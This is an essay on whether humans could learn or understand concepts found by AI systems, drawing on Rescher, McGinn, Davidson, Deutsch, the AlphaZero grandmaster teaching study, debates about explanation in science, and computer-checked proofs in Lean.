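The astronomer Carl Sagan expected people to be able to converse with intelligent extraterrestrials about mathematics and physics, since the same laws hold everywhere. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher named this the "one world, one science" argument and rejected it. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, he holds that a science depends on the inquirers' bodies, needs and culture as well as on nature. Creatures like jellyfish, in a sea with few solid objects to measure, might develop a geometry of flexible shapes instead of fixed lengths. He concluded that we could not understand the science of remote aliens from our own position. Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, similarly suggests that human physics may reflect human minds and cultures, and that aliens might understand time and causality differently.

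Other beings would plausibly start from other concepts. Keaton (2017), in *Science is indeed special*, imagines a planet whose microscopic inhabitants see single photons and feel single atoms, so that quantum jumps are part of their everyday experience. Humans have no such experience, but they discovered quantum mechanics with the help of instruments. They also worked out how bats navigate by ultrasound, which no human can hear. Senses affect where an inquiry starts, but these examples suggest that the senses limit inquiry much less than Rescher supposed.

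Rescher's comparison also weakens his conclusion. He likens alien science to the science of the remote future, which we cannot understand either. But Newton could not have understood quantum mechanics in 1700 because nobody had yet developed the ideas that lead to it. Students with the same kind of brain now learn it at university. The comparison therefore supports the claim that alien science would use concepts we have not learned. To show that we could never learn them, Rescher would need another premise about the limits of human minds.

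AI is also less alien than Rescher's jellyfish. Language models learn from human writing, and even a system trained without human examples can arrive at human concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between its internal representations and the concepts human players use. Very different learners may develop similar concepts when they face the same problem, although chess is a problem that humans designed.

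### Cognitive closure

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn proposed the kind of limit that Rescher's argument depends on. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory that it cannot grasp with any concepts it is able to form. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't. Since the human brain also evolved, McGinn saw no reason to expect it to grasp everything. A property we couldn't grasp would be just as real and natural as any other.

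McGinn's main example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People know their own experiences by introspection, but they can't learn about brain tissue that way. They can study the brain with microscopes and scanners, but these show only cells and chemicals. McGinn argued that neither introspection nor observation can supply a concept that links experience to the brain, because scientists who try to explain physical observations will only introduce more physical concepts.

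That last step is doubtful, because scientists have often introduced concepts very unlike what they observed. The wave function, for example, looks nothing like the coloured lines in hydrogen's spectrum that it helps explain. McGinn could reply that a wave function is still a physical concept, but he would then need a reason to think that no future extension of physics could cover experience.

The comparison with animals is more persuasive, but human brains could have limits even if nothing explicable lies beyond them. People also extend their abilities with writing, mathematical notation and teaching, which rats do not have. A long record of failure isn't good evidence that a problem is beyond human understanding, since mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded. The claim is difficult to test because nobody can produce a clear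 example. Anyone who understood a theory supposedly beyond human understanding would have shown that people can understand it.

### Whether a wholly untranslatable scheme makes sense

Donald Davidson thought the idea of a completely alien way of thinking was incoherent. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he identified a conceptual scheme with a language, or with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language we could not translate at all.

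Believers in such schemes say that each one fits the evidence in its own way. Davidson replied that a set of sentences that fits all the possible evidence is simply true. An alien scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he denied that we understand what this means. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a definition of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for every sentence:

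"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence on the left. Davidson thought that this captured our best understanding of truth, and that we therefore cannot make sense of truth in a language apart from translation.

This premise is open to question because it may confuse what people could recognise as true with what is true. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. If one of them guessed that there were truths none of them could ever understand, he would be right, although he could not state any of them. Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, warns of a similar error she calls "conceptual speciesism", the habit of measuring everything by human categories. Astrobiologists look for water and carbon compounds because the only life they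 know depends on them, so they could miss life with a different chemistry. Similarly, someone who calls something a language only if humans can translate it could fail to recognise a language.

Davidson's argument is stronger as a point about evidence. If a machine printed symbols with no connection to anything people could observe, we would have no reason to call them science. But the AI systems in this debate produce drug candidates, weather forecasts and detector designs, which people can test, so translation would fail at most in part.

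Davidson treated partial failure of translation separately. He argued that to interpret anyone, we have to assume that most of what they believe is true, since otherwise we could not work out what their words mean. We can make sense of a failure to translate part of a language only if we can translate much of the rest, and even then we cannot draw a sharp line between different concepts and different beliefs. This does not show that every sentence must have a translation. A machine could share thousands of concepts with us and still use one that has no human equivalent, and that concept might explain why a drug works.

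### Untranslatable but learnable

Kuhn's incommensurability is a partial failure of this kind. By 1983 he had narrowed the idea to small groups of terms that people learn together. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". A modern chemist can often tell which gas Priestley was working with, but no modern term means what "phlogiston" meant.

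Davidson had objected that Kuhn described such theories perfectly well in modern English. Kuhn answered that learning a language is different from translating it. A historian learns to use "phlogiston" as Priestley did and then teaches readers to do the same, without finding a modern equivalent. By the same reasoning, people might learn an AI's concept even if no existing words express it. But Kuhn's examples all involve humans learning other humans' concepts, so they cannot show that people could learn the concepts of every kind of mind.

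### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can, with enough time and memory, carry out any computation that any other computer can. A laptop and a supercomputer are both universal, and differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds are physical processes a universal computer could simulate, and that human thinking has a similar universality. If he is right, another mind could be faster than ours or remember more, but people could make up the difference with machines.

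Deutsch's argument is weakest in its step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk could work through AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand and produce a brilliant move without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with chess. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Deutsch can reply that the clerk would understand if he learned to think the way the program does. But McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether a human can learn to do that. If it required rebuilding the clerk's brain, McGinn could accept that the clerk would then understand, since his claim was about minds like ours.

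Deutsch can also point out that humans already understand far more than our ancestors needed to survive. But these examples include only things people were able to understand, so they would look much the same if there were concepts humans could not learn.

### Patterns that machines use and people do not

Machines might also sort the world into categories that people would never choose. Nelson Goodman invented such a category in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but if the second is true, emeralds first examined on or after that date will be blue.

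"Grue" seems artificial because its definition includes a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that we rely on "green" because people have used it in successful predictions. A machine with a different history might rely on other categories that fit the same data. People might still be able to learn those categories, just as they can learn "grue" in about a minute. But it would be hard to notice that the machine was using "grue", because it agrees with "green" in every case so far.

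Image classifiers use patterns that people overlook. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested whether the patterns behind such mistakes carry real information. They altered each picture in a training set so that a classifier would assign it a randomly chosen category, then relabelled the picture with that category. To a person, most of the labels looked wrong. The team then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. With ten categories, it was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the invisible patterns had connected the training pictures to their labels, so they must also help to identify objects in ordinary photographs.

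The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether patterns like these are real properties of the objects or artefacts of how a network processes its data. An artefact can still be useful. For example, an ambulance siren sounds higher as it approaches, although its note has not changed. Someone who understands this effect can use it to calculate the ambulance's speed, but someone who doesn't will mistake the higher pitch for a property of the siren.

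Researchers can investigate Buckner's question even if they can't see the patterns. They could photograph the same kinds of animal with different cameras and train networks of different designs. A pattern that helps in every case probably belongs to the animals, but one that disappears when the camera changes does not.

Even a real property of this sort, such as a pattern spread over thousands of pixels, might have no description short enough for people to understand. They could define, compute and test it, but they could not hold it in mind or reason with it. This may be the most realistic form of an unlearnable concept. Deutsch's remedy, more memory, would help only if the extra memory became part of how a person thinks.

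### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best direct evidence on whether people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and humans do not, then tried to teach these ideas to four of the world's best players.

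The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games might contain concepts that human games lack. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's neural network, and counted the independent directions in which its internal activity varied, as a rough measure of the number of concepts. In one late layer, they counted 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The counts for the board positions themselves were almost equal, at 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games, so more varied positions do not explain the difference.

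To extract a concept, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's activity. If a concept explains why AlphaZero preferred a line, it should be more strongly present there than in the alternatives. They therefore required, at each step of the lines,

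v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the network's activity for the preferred line and z⁻ its activity for a worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. The method favoured lists with few non-zero numbers, so as to leave out irrelevant information. It also concentrated on positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself, since ideas learned late in training are more likely to be new to humans.

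Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them for teachability and then for novelty. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept better than patterns from human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

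The players were all current or former world champions. A blog post on Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published results are anonymous. Each player first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

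| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, but 9 points is what its counts imply.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same exchange would have left White losing. Strong players know each of these ideas, but not this way of combining them. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four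 puzzles and two of the second four.

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did no better on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because results this uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is probably real but much less certain than reported.

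It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible. A comparison group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to answer the question, but the researchers ran that comparison only with the AI students, not with the humans. They also concede it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, so a player could have learned to find the moves without being able to state the idea.

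*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, claimed that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study cannot support such a general claim, because it selected concepts for being teachable. The concepts it discarded are not evidence of unlearnable knowledge either, since many were familiar or applied to only one position. The experiment does support the claim that some ideas were missing from human games because nobody had learned them yet.

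### From chess to science

Chess is unusually easy to teach this way because AlphaZero can supply any number of puzzles, with answers that are almost always better than a human's. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent. To teach physicists a machine's idea, a researcher would need many problems that depend on it and might have to run an experiment to check each answer.

Machine-designed physics experiments are perhaps the closest thing to a set of puzzles. A machine can answer a question that humans could not by trying more combinations of familiar parts, so Krenn and Champion go too far when they argue that such an answer must contain new ideas. But physicists could study half of a group of similar designs, then try to improve the other half or predict which parts matter. If they did better than physicists who had studied unrelated designs, they would have learned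 something that applied to more than one design.

The players and AlphaZero also had the same board, pieces and rules. Asimov Press points out that a stronger chess engine cannot change how the pieces move, but a more powerful scientific intelligence could change the concepts scientists use to describe the world. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current systems predict well within existing frameworks but are not set up to replace them. A system trained on nineteenth-century electrical measurements might have predicted new measurements perfectly without finding Maxwell's equations, which implied the existence of radio waves.

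Scientists also have more need than grandmasters to explain why an idea works. A grandmaster can win with the right move without being able to explain it. A physicist who wants to build a new kind of gravitational-wave detector has to convince other physicists that the design is worth the money, and they will want to know why it should work.

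## What explanation and understanding add to a correct result

Explaining something means showing why it is so, usually by identifying what it depends on. People understand it when they grasp an explanation well enough to reason about new cases. For example, a student may have memorised that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. If they also understand why, they can work out that letting some air out first would keep the pressure lower.

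### When a theory makes sense to scientists

The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed a way to tell whether scientists understand a theory. According to a review of his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with an intelligible theory, and the explanation fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.

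The theory that a gas consists of moving molecules lets a physicist see at once that heating a sealed can of gas raises the pressure inside. Heat makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. The physicist needs an equation only to find out how much the pressure rises. A neural network trained on measurements of gases might predict the pressure just as accurately, but its user would have to run it again for every new case.

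Understanding also requires more than the right equations. Ting and colleagues point out that astronomers know the forces that shape galaxies and can simulate them very accurately. But to understand how galaxies evolve, astronomers also need to know how large-scale behaviour emerges from those forces and which histories lead to which structures.

De Regt holds that a theory's intelligibility depends on scientists' skills as well as on the theory itself. Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists*, concludes that even if machines make discoveries and generate explanations, people have to take part in research to understand them. A reader of her essay asked why AI tools that apply a theory fruitfully would not make it intelligible too. The question is fair because de Regt's criterion refers to scientists without saying that they must be human.

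One of the review's criticisms is that a just-so story, made up to fit the known facts, might also pass the test. The phlogiston theory made good sense to Priestley but was wrong, so scientists still have to test theories that they find intelligible.

### What an oracle would add

Suppose a machine answered every scientific question correctly but never gave a reason. Alexander Bird holds that science makes progress when scientific knowledge accumulates. People can gain knowledge from a reliable source such as an encyclopaedia, so on his view each answer would be progress if they had good grounds to trust the machine. Bird (2022) defended this view in a lecture, *Scientific progress as the accumulation of scientific knowledge*, using cases from biology and astronomy in which scientists added to knowledge without adding to understanding. A longer catalogue of stars might be such a case.

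In *Scientific Progress*, Finnur Dellsén argues that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. The theories they use need not be exactly true. For example, the simplest theory of gases ignores collisions between molecules but still explains why pressure rises with heat, because the collisions don't affect that relationship.

Dellsén counts prediction as partial understanding. His example is someone who can predict changes in the weather from a range of barometer readings without being able to explain them. She has learned a relationship between air pressure and weather that she can apply herself. The oracle's users would have learned only to ask it for answers, one at a time, with no idea what the next would be, so it is doubtful that they would understand even in this partial sense.

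Under a later version of Dellsén's view, more of the oracle's answers could count as progress. In *The Noetic Approach*, he argues that progress consists in making information public that people can use to increase their understanding. A published list of correct protein structures would probably qualify, since biologists could look for patterns in it, but a bare "yes" to an isolated question might not.

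Philosophers have not settled the matter. In *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?*, Park (2017) argues that Dellsén's criticisms of Bird fail. Both sides could use the oracle's answers, but they differ over how much work remains afterwards. That difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to fund scientists to explain results that already work.

### Microscope, muse and scientist

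In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues used de Regt's criterion to ask what machines can contribute to understanding. They collected dozens of stories from scientists and identified three roles for machines.

One of the machine's roles is to act as a microscope, revealing data that experiments cannot yet reach. Biologists learned from simulations of the coronavirus spike protein, for instance, that the sugars attached to it do more than previously thought and behave differently when the spike is open than when it is closed.

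A machine can also suggest ideas. Chemists who ran a computer search for the structure of ammonia (NH₃) under high pressure expected densely packed molecules. The search found that alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ were more stable. The chemists recognised a process familiar from acid chemistry, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another, and they can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without running a simulation. By contrast, Krenn and colleagues imagine a machine that finds the best battery material ever made. The material could transform the industry, but chemists would gain understanding only if they could use the underlying principles elsewhere.

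In both roles, people turn the machine's output into understanding. In the remaining role, the machine gains the understanding itself, by generalising from observations and applying concepts to new phenomena. Krenn and colleagues had found no example of this by 2022. They did not count programs that rediscover known laws, because the programmers know what they are looking for and may unknowingly build hints into the code.

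It is unclear how anyone could tell whether a machine understands. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) discusses one of Krenn and colleagues' conditions, that the machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert. People can test this, but teaching and understanding do not always go together. Grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero's moves, although it cannot explain any of them. A machine might also understand a theory but teach it badly.

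### Learning from a model nobody understands

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is usually weak evidence that the model corresponds to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. She calls this problem "link uncertainty".

Her first example is a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of people. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin needed to move. The board ended up segregated, although his rule allowed coins to stay where they were outnumbered. This showed how mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had segregated any real one. Studies in the early 1990s found limited evidence that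 such preferences contribute to real segregation. That evidence made the model a better explanation of real cities, though it added nothing to what was known about the coins.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so they can use the network to help explain why a mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which made up most of the training data.

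Deep Patient, a neural network, predicts diseases from medical records. It did well on schizophrenia but surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test is little help in predicting who has the disease. The network may therefore have relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which would make it a poor guide to why people fall ill.

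The third network looked at photographs from dating sites and judged which of two people was gay. With five pictures of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But as they acknowledged, the network also used grooming and the style of the profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones.

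These cases show that evidence about the link matters, but they cannot show that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. Looking inside a model is also one way to learn about the link. Sullivan mentions a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and says that a map of which parts of a picture affect the answer can expose this kind of fault. She would reply that such a rough map is enough. That is plausible when someone can also test the classifier on a photograph of a wolf on grass, but less so when nobody can run a new test and the model's workings are the only other evidence.

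Sullivan later refined her position in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), arguing that scientists need more transparency when mistakes would do more harm. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions the comparison with Schelling's coins. The paper treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a system's behaviour without representing its causes, as Kepler's ellipses did for the planets.

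### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

An editorial in The Economist, which Infobae carried in Spanish in October 2026, argues that science should not put understanding before results. It was partly a response to mathematicians who had objected to OpenAI's machine-made proofs. The editorial points out that people take paracetamol for headaches although nobody fully understands how it works. Metformin isn't fully understood either, and if doctors had waited for a complete explanation, people with diabetes would have gone without a useful drug.

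A stronger argument on the same side is that a convincing explanation can lead doctors to give treatments that kill patients. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Doctors had understood part of the problem and acted as if they understood all of it, and it took a trial to expose the mistake.

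Paracetamol shows the value of explanation, even though scientists may not fully know how it relieves pain. They do know how it poisons people. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a toxic substance and neutralises it with a compound called glutathione. An overdose uses up the glutathione, and the toxin then destroys liver cells. Researchers worked this out in the 1970s and used the explanation to identify an antidote, acetylcysteine, which the body uses to make more glutathione. They could not have identified it from a record of which patients had died, however long. Acetylcysteine nearly always prevents serious liver damage if patients get it within about eight hours of an overdose.

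Explanation also helps doctors see when metformin will become dangerous. The kidneys remove it from the body, and too much of it can contribute to a life-threatening build-up of lactic acid, so doctors avoid it in people with severe kidney disease. They can also extend the warning to cases that no trial covered, such as kidney failure caused by dehydration. A system that had only learned to predict from past patients might miss such a case, because predictions often fail outside the conditions in which they were tested.

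In physics, an explanation can expose an error in a measurement. In 2011 researchers on OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos from a laboratory near Geneva had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos moving that fast would lose much of their energy on the way by creating other particles. A neighbouring experiment found no such loss. The OPERA team later traced the early arrival mainly to a badly connected cable. Physicists could check the result by looking for the energy loss because they understood what else would have to be true if it were right.

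The drug examples therefore show that people can manage without one particular explanation when they have good trials and extensive surrounding knowledge. They are weak support for using a drug that nobody understood at all. The Economist does not argue for anything close to that. It wants laboratories and computing power to be under the direction of people who can make an informed judgement about what AI is doing, at least until AI is reliably aligned with human interests, and it accepts that this will slow progress. Those people would need to understand a lot of science.

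### Thinking that we understand

People are poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how they worked. People tended to lower their ratings after trying to explain.

*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI makes scientists more vulnerable to this illusion of explanatory depth and to two related ones. Scientists who use AI may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. For example, a psychologist who replaces human participants with a language model will tend to ask questions that can be answered in text. Scientists may also think that an AI system has no point of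 view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. These illusions can hide the growth of a "monoculture", in which one way of doing research crowds out the rest, and science could then "produce more but understand less".

Messeri and Crockett draw on experiments in which people trusted AI more when tasks seemed objective and when they had a heavy workload. Both conditions are common in science. The argument is plausible, but it applies general psychology to scientists without measuring illusions of understanding among those who use AI, and nobody seems to have tested it directly since.

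Some later evidence fits parts of Messeri and Crockett's argument. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, cite an experiment in which people learned to use a new programming library. Those who had help from AI saved no significant time and were later worse at debugging and at understanding the concepts. The paper also cites research that associates AI use with a narrower range of topics across science. Neither finding shows an illusion of understanding, because people can be well aware that they have learned less or are studying fewer topics. To test for an illusion, researchers could have some scientists analyse data with AI and others without it, then ask them all to rate their understanding before and after explaining the result to a critic. If Messeri and Crockett are right, the ratings of those who used AI should fall further.

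### Why people might keep doing science

Heidari and Mohseni ask what would be left for human scientists if AI became more accurate, less biased and more efficient than they are. They assume this has happened, so that better models cannot make their argument obsolete. They answer that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding" in the service of human ends. This understanding is collective because it is spread among people who can question one another, and durable because each generation passes the necessary skills to the next.

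They therefore argue that a task should be given to AI only if the scientific community can still explain, defend and challenge the results, and keeps the skills to do so. Accountable people must also decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

Scientists already depend on experts whose work they cannot check, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that those experts, like the members of a large collaboration, can be questioned and held to account. They also consider an AI that knows human values perfectly and could choose research questions on everyone's behalf. Even if such an AI could predict an election with certainty, they say, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and choosing.

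Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for valuing human understanding, which are not equally strong. One is that understanding is valuable in itself. This explains why people would want to go on doing science, much as they have gone on playing chess, but it gives a patient little reason to wait longer for a cure. They would let doctors use an AI-designed drug as soon as trials showed that it worked, while researchers looked for the explanation. Doctors used general anaesthesia this way for over a century and still use lithium this way. In exceptional emergencies, they think a democratic decision could even allow the research itself to skip understanding. They admit that pursuing understanding still has a cost, because money spent on explaining old cures can't be spent on finding new ones.

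Another reason to value understanding is that it lets people notice and correct failures, including those of AI. This is the most practical reason, but it fits awkwardly with the assumption that AI is better at science, since a better scientist should also be better at finding mistakes. Heidari and Mohseni answer that a good record does not guarantee accuracy in new fields or show that a system pursues human aims, and that people need some check that does not depend entirely on the systems they are checking. They concede that this reason would matter less if people could verify the aims of AI systems.

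The remaining reason is political. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people cannot govern their world together if they cannot understand and contest what is being done to it. Yet most citizens have views on vaccination without knowing much immunology. They can rely on immunologists, who understand the subject and argue about it in public. The political argument is therefore a good reason to ensure that enough people understand the findings on which public decisions depend, but a weaker reason to keep research in general human-led.

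The paper's practical proposals are more convincing than that conclusion. Heidari and Mohseni distinguish "verified" findings, which have passed an accepted check, from "understood" ones, which members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. They propose that any paper with a result found by AI state whether a human can explain why it holds. Researchers would then try to explain the most important unexplained results first, such as those that many other findings rely on or that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

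Examiners and reviewers can ask a scientist to defend her conclusions without AI, even though they cannot see whether she thought about the problem before using it. Heidari and Mohseni invite the same questioning by disclosing that Anthropic's Claude drafted several passages of their paper and suggested the initial wording of their two-part test. They also recommend that young researchers learn the core skills of their field without AI, because people who never learn those skills cannot later come to understand a verified finding. Mathematicians already have a large backlog of verified results to understand. OpenAI released hundreds of machine-made results in October 2026, and software can check many of the proofs even if no one knows why the theorems are true.

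## Mathematical proofs that no human has followed

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced that they had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. An earlier proof done by hand was wrong. Alfred Kempe published it in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later.

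Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest regions. They listed more than a thousand arrangements of neighbouring regions and showed that the map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that it could contain none. If it contained one, someone could shrink that arrangement, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original. So no such map exists. Appel and Haken did the first half of the argument by hand, but the second half took more than a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it on paper.

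### Whether a proof has to be readable

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof of the four-colour theorem had changed mathematics. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read one through and find it convincing. Mathematicians believed the central step of this one because a computer had carried it out and they had good reason to think the computer worked. Physicists rely on experiments in the same way, so Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on empirical evidence.

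Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who at first proves his results in the usual way but later starts to write that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it himself. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. The difference is how much evidence we have that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always relied on empirical assumptions, since anyone who accepts a long calculation assumes that whoever did it made no mistakes. These replies don't refute Tymoczko's main point, because belief in the theorem does depend on machines having worked properly, but they do show that this kind of dependence was not new.

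Kenny Easwaran proposed a more precise standard in 2009. He held that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that an expert who considers the steps should become convinced without taking the author's word for anything. His standard explains why mathematicians reject some arguments that are almost certainly right. To test whether a large odd number is prime, a computer can pick smaller numbers at random and do a short calculation with each. If the large number is not prime, at least three-quarters of the possible picks will expose it, so the chance that it passes 50 random picks is at most 1 in 4^50, or about 1 in 10^30. Published proofs are wrong far more often than that. But a reader given the 50 picks has to trust that the author chose them at random and did not keep only the ones that exposed nothing.

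A published computer proof comes closer to Easwaran's standard, because readers can run the program themselves and don't have to trust the author. They still have to trust the program and the machine, which is different from considering the steps of the proof.

### Why some proofs have to be long

Some theorems may have no proof that a person could read. Kurt Gödel announced a result in 1936, now called the speed-up theorem, that helps to explain why. Take a formal system S, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and consider this sentence:

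No proof of this sentence in S has fewer than 10^100 symbols.

If S contained a shorter proof, the sentence would be false. S could also prove it false by checking the short proof, so S would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true if S is consistent. S can even prove it, because only finitely many strings have fewer than 10^100 symbols, and a proof in S can check that none of them proves the sentence. But that proof needs at least 10^100 symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

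The previous paragraph nevertheless gave a short argument that the sentence is true. That argument depends on S being consistent, which Gödel had already shown S cannot prove. In a stronger system that includes this assumption, the sentence has a short proof. Gödel's theorem generalises the example by showing that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length n in the stronger system but none shorter than f(n) in S.

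Theorems that are not about themselves can also have long proofs. Suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any theorem's statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this, so no computer can calculate such a limit. For some theorems, the shortest proof in a given system must therefore be vastly longer than the statement.

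Nobody has shown that any famous problem belongs in this category. The length of a first proof is a poor guide to whether one does, because later proofs can be shorter. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues proved the four-colour theorem again with only 633 arrangements, although they still needed a computer.

### What a proof assistant checks

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that equal spheres cannot be packed more tightly than grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on large computations. After years of work, a panel of 12 referees was 99% certain that it was right but could not check everything. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a formal language so that programs called proof assistants could check every step. The programs finished verifying it in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four-colour theorem.

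Most of the machine-made results of 2026 use a proof assistant called Lean. A user or an AI system writes a statement in Lean's language and then a proof. Lean passes the proof to its kernel, a fairly small program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The AI that wrote the proof does not need to be reliable, because the kernel will reject a bad step from any source.

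People still have to trust the kernel, which could contain a bug. They can reduce this risk by also checking the proof with kernels written by other programmers. They also have to trust the axioms. Lean has three standard axioms and can list the ones any theorem depends on, so anyone can see whether the author has added another or used the keyword "sorry" to mark a gap in the proof.

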